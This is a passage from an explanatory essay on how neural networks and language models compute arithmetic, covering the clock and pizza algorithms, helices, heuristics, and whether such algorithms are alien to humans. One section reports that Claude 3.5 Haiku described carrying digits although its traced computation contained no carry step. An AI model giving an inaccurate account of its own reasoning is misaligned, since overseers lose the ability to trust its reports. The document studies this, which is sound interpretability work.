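| Square wave | 79.7% | 98.6% |

Each type of neuron works better with the shape found in networks trained with that type. Swaroop suggests that training favours the more accurate shape, although the comparison doesn't show this directly.

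The training conditions may affect how square the waves become. The main frequency accounts for 100% of the variation in a cosine and 81% in a square wave. In most neurons of the ReLU networks that Morwani and colleagues trained, the main frequency accounted for about 90%. The theory therefore predicts the frequencies and shifts of these neurons better than it predicts the exact shape of their weights.

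### Learning from part of the table

The theorems about margins and competing frequencies both assume training on the whole addition table, so they cannot explain why a network trained on only part of it computes the remaining sums correctly, or why it starts to do so only late in training.

Early in training, a network's internal features hardly change. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that at this stage, a model that treats all the symbols alike must train on at least a fixed share of the table to do well on unseen questions, however large the modulus. This limit no longer applies once the features start to change. Networks with squaring neurons can then generalise from far fewer examples if they fit the training data with suitably small weights.

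The general method may start to form before the test score improves. In an experiment with a quarter of the table held out, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found that one frequency was already emerging in each neuron by the end of memorisation, along with traces of others. Weight decay later removed those traces, much as in the final phase Nanda and colleagues had described.

Swaroop found more striking evidence by training networks with wrong answers for 30% of the training questions. These networks got only 0.40% of unseen questions right, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves that kept the neuron's main frequency and shifts. The repaired networks averaged 95.8%. The damaged networks had evidently stored most of the information the algorithm needs, though the repair also supplied the right wave shapes and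 made all the neurons equally strong.

### From addition to groups

Morwani and colleagues extended their margin theorem to groups whose irreducible representations can all be written with real numbers. In a network with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single representation. The network as a whole uses every representation except the trivial one if the group's characters meet a certain condition, as they do for permutations of up to five objects. For groups that fail the condition, some nontrivial representations may also be missing.

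The theorem also requires many neurons, 1,190 for permutations of five objects, whereas Chughtai and colleagues used 128. This may be one reason their networks learned only some of the representations.

In June 2026, He and colleagues proved that, for every finite group, training from almost every random start leads each neuron to settle on one non-trivial irreducible representation or a complex-conjugate pair. Their network has one layer of squaring neurons and separate weights for the left and right inputs, and it trains on the complete table. They show that training increases a quantity much like the sum of triple products above. Every other point where training could stop is either unstable or reachable only from exceptional starting points.

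The theorem also describes how a neuron uses its representation. With 4 × 4 matrices, each of the neuron's three lists of weights could be any mixture of the 16 matrix entries. Training reduces each mixture to one determined by two vectors, so the left weight for x has the form b · ρ(x)a. The right and output weights have matching forms that share these vectors. Apart from the squaring, this is the form of a neuron in the ρ-set circuit that Wu and colleagues found.

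However, the theorem allows the vectors to point in any direction, not just the directions in a ρ-set. The proof therefore explains why neurons use a single representation but not why their values are constant on cosets. The proof also doesn't settle whether GCR or the coset circuit better describes the original networks.

Other limits come from the way He and colleagues simplified training. They first keep the network's overall scale small and fixed, and use an approximate loss that is accurate only while the logits are small. The theorem covers this approximate training over unlimited time, but they show that the approximation stays close to real training only for a limited time. In a second stage, they freeze the learned patterns and train only the scale. The loss then falls to zero if the network already gives the right answer the highest logit. They prove that very wide networks meet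 this condition when the order of the inputs doesn't matter, as in addition. For other groups, they rely on experiments, including one with a group of 21 elements.

### Whether anyone could have predicted them

These proofs don't depend on measurements from a trained network, so a mathematician could in principle have worked out in advance that a wide network of squaring neurons would add with waves. But the proofs came after the discoveries. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain findings they called unexpected and intriguing, and they could choose neurons and a weight penalty that made the analysis possible.

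Researchers' expectations before seeing the results are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. Chughtai and colleagues correctly expected representations to matter for permutations but were wrong about which representations. McCracken and colleagues wrongly expected exact remainders for composite moduli.

Predicting which solution training will find requires knowing where training starts as well as which solution is best. In the analysis by He and colleagues, representations with smaller matrices can reach a higher value of the quantity that training increases, but in their experiments the initial advantage of representations with larger matrices seems to have outweighed this.

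In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine wrote that the representations that training selects are still something "we discover after the fact". Levine argues that this matters for safety because networks that do equally well in training can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned.

Levine poses the missing prediction as an open problem, which is to calculate the probability of each possible set of representations for a given group, network width and strength of weight decay. Three months earlier, he and colleagues had solved a simpler version. They proved that for groups where the order of combining elements doesn't matter, each neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial representation. But they treated the neurons as separate and left out weight decay, so their result can't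 be used to predict which few frequencies a network like Nanda's will keep.

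## Looking for the same algorithms in large language models

Levine's open problem concerns networks trained on a single table. Developers train large language models to predict what comes next in ordinary text, and the models learn arithmetic in the process. Nanda had hoped that the rotation algorithm might appear in them too. At first there seems little reason to expect it, because ordinary sums don't wrap round (60 + 70 is 130, not 17).

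Decimal addition does involve small modular sums, however. The last digit of a sum is the sum of the two numbers' last digits modulo 10. Studies of language models usually describe a wave by its period, the number of steps after which it repeats. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it can represent the last digit. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In most of the models below, a whole number of up to three digits is also a single token. Each token starts as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes through dozens of layers. In every layer, attention and a hidden layer of neurons both add to the values in this list. The model computes the logits for the next token from the last token's final list.

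### Rough size and last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. The researchers converted the running list after each of the 48 layers into logits to see what the model would have answered. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right number.

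The parts of the model contributed in two ways. Some raised the logits of all numbers near the answer, and others raised all numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, one hidden layer favoured the even numbers, since 108 is even. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A wave of period 2.5 repeats exactly twice in every five numbers, so it helps to identify the remainder modulo 5.)

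The researchers then removed either the slow waves, with periods above about 10, or the fast ones. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Where they removed the waves | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Hidden layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors were consistent with these separate roles. Without slow waves in the hidden layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit, while removing fast waves from attention led to errors of less than 6.

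The fast waves came from the earlier training on text. When the team trained the same network only on sums, starting from random weights, it developed no such waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, with wrong answers often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when the team gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text and kept them fixed. Networks trained on modular addition develop waves without any training on text, presumably because modular addition wraps round, unlike ordinary addition within a small range.

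Zhou's team suspected that larger models work the same way, partly because all the wrong answers they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by multiples of 10. This is weak evidence, because someone using the schoolbook method who makes a mistake in the tens column would also be off by a multiple of 10.

### Waves that hide the remainder

Two years later, the same four researchers and Mikhail Belkin showed in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that waves in the embeddings are weaker evidence of an algorithm than they seem. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including recent ones such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in much older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared when they used no model and just counted how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, which is probably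 enough to produce the peaks.

A strong wave can be useless for reading a number's last digit. Suppose a model places each number below 100 on a line, at a position equal to its last digit plus a tenth of its tens digit. The numbers ending in 3 then lie between 3.0 and 3.9, and one can read the last digit from the position. Now let the position be the last digit plus the whole tens digit. The numbers 12, 21 and 30 all land on 3, so one can no longer read the last digit from the position. But the average position of the numbers ending in 3 is still 1 higher than that of the numbers ending in 2, and the wave of period 10 is exactly as strong as before.

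Fu and colleagues found this difference in real networks of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same text. They tested how well a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance, even though its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn with the original frequencies, the transformer's waves remained but its score fell to chance.

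They list the work of Nanda's team among the studies that inferred too much from such peaks. The criticism is weaker there for two reasons. Every number appears about equally often in a modular addition table, so differences in how often numbers appear cannot create the waves, and Nanda's team also matched the output weights to the trigonometric identities. The criticism matters a good deal for language models, because researchers often looked at the embeddings first.

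Training on sums can also create a usable structure. Llama 3 splits longer numbers into groups of up to three digits, so a model that adds them has to produce each group as a sum modulo 1,000. Fu's team found that networks trained from scratch on such sums developed circles. When the sums fit in one token, the result depended on the training method.

### Numbers on a helix

A stronger test is to change the waves inside a working model. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did this with three models not trained specially for arithmetic. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

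They proposed that a model represents a number a by mixing nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily, and the others trace circles. With a single circle, the numbers would lie along a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

To test the helix, they used patching, copying part of a model's internal state from one question into another. They ran GPT-J on one sum, then on a second sum with a different first number, and replaced the state at that number with the state from the first run. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, and inserting the circles without the straight line raised it by 6.83. An ordinary polynomial with as many terms raised it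 by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no real effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

The helix does less well on some other tasks. A general-purpose summary of the same size restored more of the answer than the helix did when GPT-J had to divide a number by 5 and drop the remainder, multiply it by 1.5, or solve x − a = 0 for x. The models seem to store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

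Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b. Attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the helices for a and b to the last token. Hidden layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. GPT-J could still answer 80% of the questions using about 1% of the neurons, with the rest held at their averages. Replacing the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

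Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b. The clock and the pizza differ in that step, since both begin with circles and end with waves in a + b. The evidence therefore supports addition with waves but does not show which kind. They acknowledge that the models may use several methods besides the clock, especially Llama, where the helix for a + b had a weaker effect.

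They also tested why a model might use circles instead of a number line. A straight line explained 99.7% of the variance in GPT-J's representations of numbers. But adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors in position are enough to make the answer wrong. Circles with short periods make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart, as the extra frequencies do in Nanda's network.

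### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argued that the models combine many narrow rules of thumb, which the researchers call a bag of heuristics, rather than following a robust algorithm or looking up memorised answers.

The evidence came from single neurons in Llama3-8B. The team selected the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers for each of the four basic operations. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore slightly raised the logit of the right answer, 158. Other neurons responded when the first number was even, or when a number left a certain remainder when divided. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the selected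 neurons to at least one such rule. It counted a match when the questions that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the rule covers.

The team then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the questions covered by the rule, and by less on other questions. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same question did much more damage than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

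The questions the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than those it got right, so a lack of rules does not seem to explain its mistakes. On the questions it got wrong, the applicable neurons gave the correct answer less support in total, and some failed to respond to questions that their rule should have covered.

In Pythia, the rules accumulated gradually over training, and the team found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method. This differs from grokking, where the network memorises answers first. However, the earliest version of Pythia the team examined could already do arithmetic reasonably well, so they may have missed an earlier phase.

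Nikankin and colleagues consider the account based on waves only partial, but the two accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave of period 2, and a neuron that responds to a broad range of answers resembles part of a slow wave. Narrow tests can also combine into an algorithm. The coset circuit for permutations consists of 25 of them, and in the aCRT each frequency only narrows the choice. Those circuits are reliable because their tests are complete and balanced, so the right answer always scores highest, whereas the rules in Llama3-8B were uneven and the model made mistakes.

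The researchers point out that they defined the rules themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the neurons. They also studied only models that store several digits in one token, and models that use one token per digit might work differently.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't use the clock to add months modulo 12, although language models also arrange the months in a circle, which suggests that they could.

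The researchers first located the directions in the model's internal state that carried each quantity. The month and the number of months to add were available just before the hidden layer of layer 18, and the result appeared just after it. They could not reliably find the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was done.

Patching then gave direct evidence of the intermediate sum. When the researchers copied the model's state for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition question, the model tended to answer 14, and never the name of a month. Copying the state for 6 + 8 into a month question produced February. Even when the model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", the copied state often produced 30, the correct sum, so the model could evidently add the numbers and then fail to convert the sum to a month.

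The sum consisted of waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and these periods were the same for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They all divide 100, so each wave has the same value at 14 and 114. In some of the patching experiments, the model did answer 114.

Much of layer 18's contribution to addition came from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its hidden layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fell into groups by period, like those in Nanda's network, and each group's contributions added up to an arrow pointing at the answer on a circle for that period. For 18 + 4, the arrows for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 indicate the remainders 0, 2, 2 and 2. These remainders fit 2, 22, 42 and so on, so waves with longer periods are needed to determine which is the answer.

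Feucht and colleagues also came closer to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums, applies a smooth function similar to the ReLU to one of them, and multiplies the results. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one sum mainly for the starting point and the other for the amount to add. One neuron, for example, combined a response to hours divisible by 5 with a response to additions of 1, 6 or 11 hours. The small networks had to obtain such products from attention or from the ReLU's nonlinearity, whereas every neuron in Llama multiplies by design. For plain sums such as 18 + 4, however, all 28 neurons mixed the two inputs, and the calculation is harder to follow.

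The rules of thumb look more orderly in this study. Two of the 28 neurons handle odd and even sums, and switching off only these two shifts probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Each neuron looks like a simple heuristic on its own, but it also has a specific role in a system of waves. The result covers one layer of one model, and the researchers did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

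The choice of frequencies is also less arbitrary in language models than in the small networks. Nanda's five networks each had their own set, because no frequency has a natural advantage when the modulus is prime. The same periods recur in language models because people write numbers in base ten.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic found a similar division between size and last digit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's hidden layers with an approximate copy built from 30 million features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influenced which others on a given question, then checked the result by suppressing features in the real model.

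"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it studied added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other computed the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it also responded in texts that contain no sum. In a list of scientific references, it helped to predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

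They then asked Claude how it had found 95. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. But the features active while it produced the answer were the same as before. Claude's description was partly right, since both methods use a memorised table for single digits, but the traced paths contained no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

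Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. A missing step in a tracing is therefore only modest evidence that the model doesn't perform it.

### Carrying and longer numbers

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, from November 2026, argues that because carrying is essential to addition, circuits without it may be incidental to what a model really does. It notes that other researchers have detected information about carries inside models without showing that the models use it.

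The two-path method doesn't need a separate carry, at least for small numbers. If the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the estimate and the last digit together determine the sum. GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this. Its wrong answers were most often 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that this error was no more likely when the last digits added up to more than 10.

Addition of longer numbers is harder to explain this way, because estimating a large sum to within 5 is very demanding. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) describes a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, trained further on arithmetic. The last digits of both inputs could be read inside the model, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Improving how the model represented numbers did not solve the problem, and accuracy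 still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

Researchers have good evidence that language models store numbers as waves and produce results by combining a rough size with remainders. They have a partial account of the multiplication between these two steps, and no complete account of how a model handles a long sum. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in these models as an open problem. The most detailed studies cover models released by 2024, which answered in a single step. A model that writes out its working could follow the schoolbook method in its text, regardless of how its neurons compute each digit.

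### Counting characters

One of the clearest relatives of the clock algorithm comes from predicting line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width, a task with no explicit sums. If the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, a next word that needs ten won't fit. A language model has to work this out from tokens, which don't come with character counts.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve. The curve lies mostly in six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variation between the model's average internal states for counts from 1 to 150. A similar curve represents the line width.

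Certain attention heads compare the count with the line width. A head's response depends on the dot product of two lists of numbers, which is large when the lists point in similar directions. These heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The response then peaks when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. This is similar to the clock's third step, which turns the sum back by each candidate answer.

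If the model stored the count and the width as lengths along a straight axis, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the line of text filled up instead of peaking near the end. Even with a curve, one head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several with different offsets, much as the small networks combine frequencies. Later, the model stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate words that fit from words that don't.

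The researchers tested the account by changing the six-dimensional representation of position, which changed where the model broke the line. They also looked for text that would disrupt the counting heads. Some of these heads attend to the symbols @@, which mark a position in files that record changes to computer code. Inserting @@ in an ordinary sentence diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line break, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

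The team first looked for a straight scale and found one that explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, although the model's own representation was curved. They made little progress until they examined features extracted from the model by an automatic procedure that was not told what to look for. They used those features to identify the counts and widths, and then worked out the curves. In the work on modular multiplication, the right coordinates were known in advance from algebra, whereas here the first clues came from the features. The team still knew which task they were studying, however, and could vary the line width at will. They did not establish how the model arrives at a width when earlier lines differ in length.

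## What naming an algorithm shows about alien computation

People who call a network's computation alien may mean that nobody has described the method yet, that people don't do the task that way, or that the method depends on concepts people lack and could never learn. Analysing a network affects each of these claims differently.

### New, unlike ours, or out of reach

The pizza algorithm was new in 2023, in the sense that Zhong and colleagues knew of no earlier description of it, and the coset circuit was new in the same sense a year later. An algorithm stops being strange in this way as soon as somebody writes it down, so we learn little about networks when that happens.

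The networks' methods resemble human ones in some ways but not others. Hardly anyone adds 60 and 70 by multiplying cosines, but people do add hours by picturing a hand moving round a clock. The network's method differs mainly in using several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. Turning multiplication into addition is even more familiar, since engineers did it with printed logarithm tables and slide rules for over three centuries. A person would combine two permutations by following each object from place to place. A pair of neurons in the coset circuit makes one such check, but the network makes all 25 at once and relies mostly on the negative results.

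Chughtai and colleagues' claim that different things come naturally to networks and to people is about what each does in practice. A method that is unnatural for people can still be easy to explain to them, but explaining it doesn't remove the difference. However well researchers understand Claude's two paths to 95, those paths still differ from the schoolbook method it described.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the strongest sense of "alien" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which compares the concepts a machine uses with those a person understands. The person may need only a good explanation to understand some of the machine's extra concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "alien concepts" for those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

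Researchers explained all the named algorithms with school trigonometry and university algebra, so none of them contains a concept alien to humans. That refutes the claim that trained networks always compute in ways people can't understand. It doesn't rule out alien concepts in other networks, because an algorithm gets a name only after somebody has at least partly understood it. Unexplained networks don't settle the question either, since the multiplication networks also looked unstructured at first.

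Whether an algorithm is understandable also depends on who is trying to understand it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes explaining a system to ordinary people from explaining it to theorists. Someone who remembers school trigonometry can follow the clock algorithm, but they would need to know group theory to follow the work on permutations.

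### What the names do

Some of the names describe a mechanism, others give a picture, and one groups many networks under a common template.

| Name | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier multiplication | The network multiplies waves | Whether attention or the ReLU does so |
| Group composition via representations (GCR) | The network multiplies matrices | How a single ReLU layer could do so |
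| Coset circuit | Neurons test which cosets contain the answer | How much each test should count |
| Clock | Two angles add up on the rim of a circle | Which parts of the network add them |
| Pizza | A midpoint falls in a slice of the disc | How the neurons identify the slice |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem (aCRT) | Several frequencies together narrow down the answer | How the network computes each frequency |

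If a name describes a mechanism, experiments can contradict it fairly directly. GCR, for example, is the wrong description of a network that never multiplies matrices. A name that evokes a picture is easier to remember but harder to refute, because several mechanisms may fit the picture. The template that McCracken and colleagues proposed is the least informative about any single network because it covers the most networks.

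Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr that helps sort these names. Marr separated the goal and general strategy of a computation from the algorithm that carries it out, and both from the physical machinery. The aCRT mostly describes a strategy, while the clock and the pizza describe algorithms that could carry it out. At the level of machinery, researchers can read every weight, but knowing all the weights was never enough to understand the network.

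A name can stay in use after researchers have challenged the explanation behind it. In 2026 Chen and colleagues extended GCR to multiplication with composite moduli, although two studies of permutation networks had already explained the results without matrix multiplication. Nguyen named a multiplication algorithm the Discrete-Log Clock without testing whether it worked like the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The spread of a name shows that researchers find the idea useful, which is weak evidence that any particular network works that way.

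Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for judging the explanation behind a name. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. The ideal versions of GCR and the coset circuit have equivalent outputs on permutations, so only the stricter standard can tell them apart.

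Even the stricter standard doesn't specify how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim by Dmitry Vaintrob, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The field also has no agreed definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of the clock and pizza networks but disagree about whether those networks use the same algorithm.

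### Old mathematics for new algorithms

On the most optimistic interpretation, the networks looked strange because researchers lacked the right vocabulary for them, though it already existed in mathematics. Describing the networks took Fourier analysis, cosets, characters and discrete logarithms, which are all more than a century old, and did not require a new branch of mathematics.

In 2020, after studying networks that recognise images, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which says that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If this is true, a vocabulary developed for one network should help describe others.

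The other is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. In most physical systems, only a small summary of the details matters from a distance. For example, most predictions about a gas require its temperature and pressure, but not the position of each molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that many kinds of learner will settle on the same summaries, and that these are largely the ones people already use.

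Chess provides some support. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what its network represented. The network did not represent any of these concepts before training.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a more general version, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. They assume people have plenty of time, memory aids and well-made explanations, so nobody has to hold a whole network in mind. As evidence that some networks contain real algorithms, they cite Nanda's work on addition and the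 proofs for permutation networks, on which Jaburi also worked.

They present the principle as a conjecture on which the field depends, and offer no argument that either form of it is true. They also leave open exactly which systems it covers. They think researchers should consider working on something else if the weak form turns out to be false.

The arithmetic cases support only part of this optimism. The small networks use waves as one another do, but people rarely add that way. The networks and mathematicians are working on the same highly symmetric task. The proofs by Morwani's and He's teams show how that symmetry steers training towards representations, which are what mathematicians study in representation theory to understand such symmetry. It is therefore understandable that the networks match the textbook on these tasks. Judging the tone of a letter has no known symmetry of this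 kind. Wentworth's hypothesis is also about the physical world, so tables of exact sums are at best an indirect test of it.

### How researchers chose the cases

A sceptic can reply that these successes come from a biased sample, since researchers picked tasks whose mathematics they already knew. In his review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says he "semi-accidentally" chose a problem that was unusually easy to analyse this way, because the model was small and the task clean.

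Stander and colleagues similarly argue that, across the field, projects on small models have succeeded largely because a distinct circuit emerged that captured the true nature of the task. Where no such circuit forms, there may be nothing for the same methods to find. Stander and colleagues also note that other researchers have shown how networks can resist these methods.

The choice of networks added to the bias. Stander's team analysed only networks that had fully learned the task, partly because such networks tend to have cleaner circuits. Zhong's team left out most of its networks because they lacked circular embeddings, and Yip's team could apply its main check to only 100 of its 151 networks. Failed analyses are also less likely to be published, so nobody knows how many networks researchers tried to understand and gave up on.

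Later surveys partly answer the objection about networks by measuring how often the explanation fails, which can't be done with a single showcase network. McCracken's team tested thousands of networks across several designs, and Wu's team reported how many of its 100 networks did not fit the explanation.

Knowing the mathematics also helped less than the objection suggests. Chughtai's and Stander's teams studied the same task and network design, with the same textbooks available, but reached different conclusions. Textbooks describe the group's cosets and representations but don't show which of them a network will use, or how. The pizza algorithm also came as a surprise, even though modular addition was already a well-studied task.

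The choice of tasks remains a serious problem because it prevents anyone from estimating how often strange-looking computations have simple descriptions, though one good example is enough to show that some do. A blind test would help. One team could train networks on tasks with and without known mathematical structure, and another could analyse them without being told which was which. None of the arithmetic studies worked this way.

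### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. The researchers expect close inspection to reveal differences even in concepts that the two seem to share, such as the sentiment of a text. They therefore treat understanding AI as a communication problem and propose new words (neologisms), some for human concepts that machines need to learn and others for machine concepts that people need to learn.

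A good word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. On this view, a description of a network's outputs alone would be too coarse, and a complete map of its circuits is too detailed to serve as understanding. Hewitt and colleagues note that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of it.

New words might also keep researchers from seeing only what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. The familiar word suggests that the model represents sentiment the way people do. A new word would remind researchers that it probably doesn't.

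Hewitt and colleagues value words that combine, as "house" does in "houseboat", and the arithmetic name "pizza" soon led to "accompanying pizza". But the arithmetic names all borrow familiar words, whose usual meanings can mislead, as with the Discrete-Log Clock.

One objection is that longer descriptions in ordinary language would work just as well as new names. Hewitt and colleagues agree that any concept may have such a description, but say it could be too long to be practical in conversation. Their disagreement with the optimists is therefore narrower than their title suggests. For the arithmetic networks, at least, both sides can say that the definitions came from existing mathematics and that new names made them convenient to use.

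Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve, since recent models communicate much better than earlier ones. But Hewitt and colleagues think the gap will probably widen once machines exceed human abilities, because people don't yet know how to do what such machines do.

To show that their proposal is practical, they added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google, by training only the new words' embeddings. One word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the correct number. Its guesses varied much more when the prompt included the new word.

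That experiment taught a human concept to a machine. Another tried to learn a concept from the machine, using a word for responses that Gemma itself would rate highly. When the researchers asked for a recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe, although they had never trained the word in the negative. Gemma rated the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The word evidently captured something about the model's preferences. But people already have words for effusive writing and for refusals, so this is not a concept they lacked.

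### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A better test would be whether people can learn a concept they don't already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with others it had rejected. They looked for candidate concepts, which were directions in the network's internal activity along which the chosen continuation scored consistently higher, using as few neurons as possible. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

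The researchers kept only candidate concepts that were both teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether that version improved on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They counted a concept as novel if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduced it better than patterns from human games did, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

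One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster made a natural move, developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero trade its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, it gave up 9 points of material for 6, but it had the better position.

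Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
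|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. One of them described an idea in AlphaZero's play as useful but "not natural".

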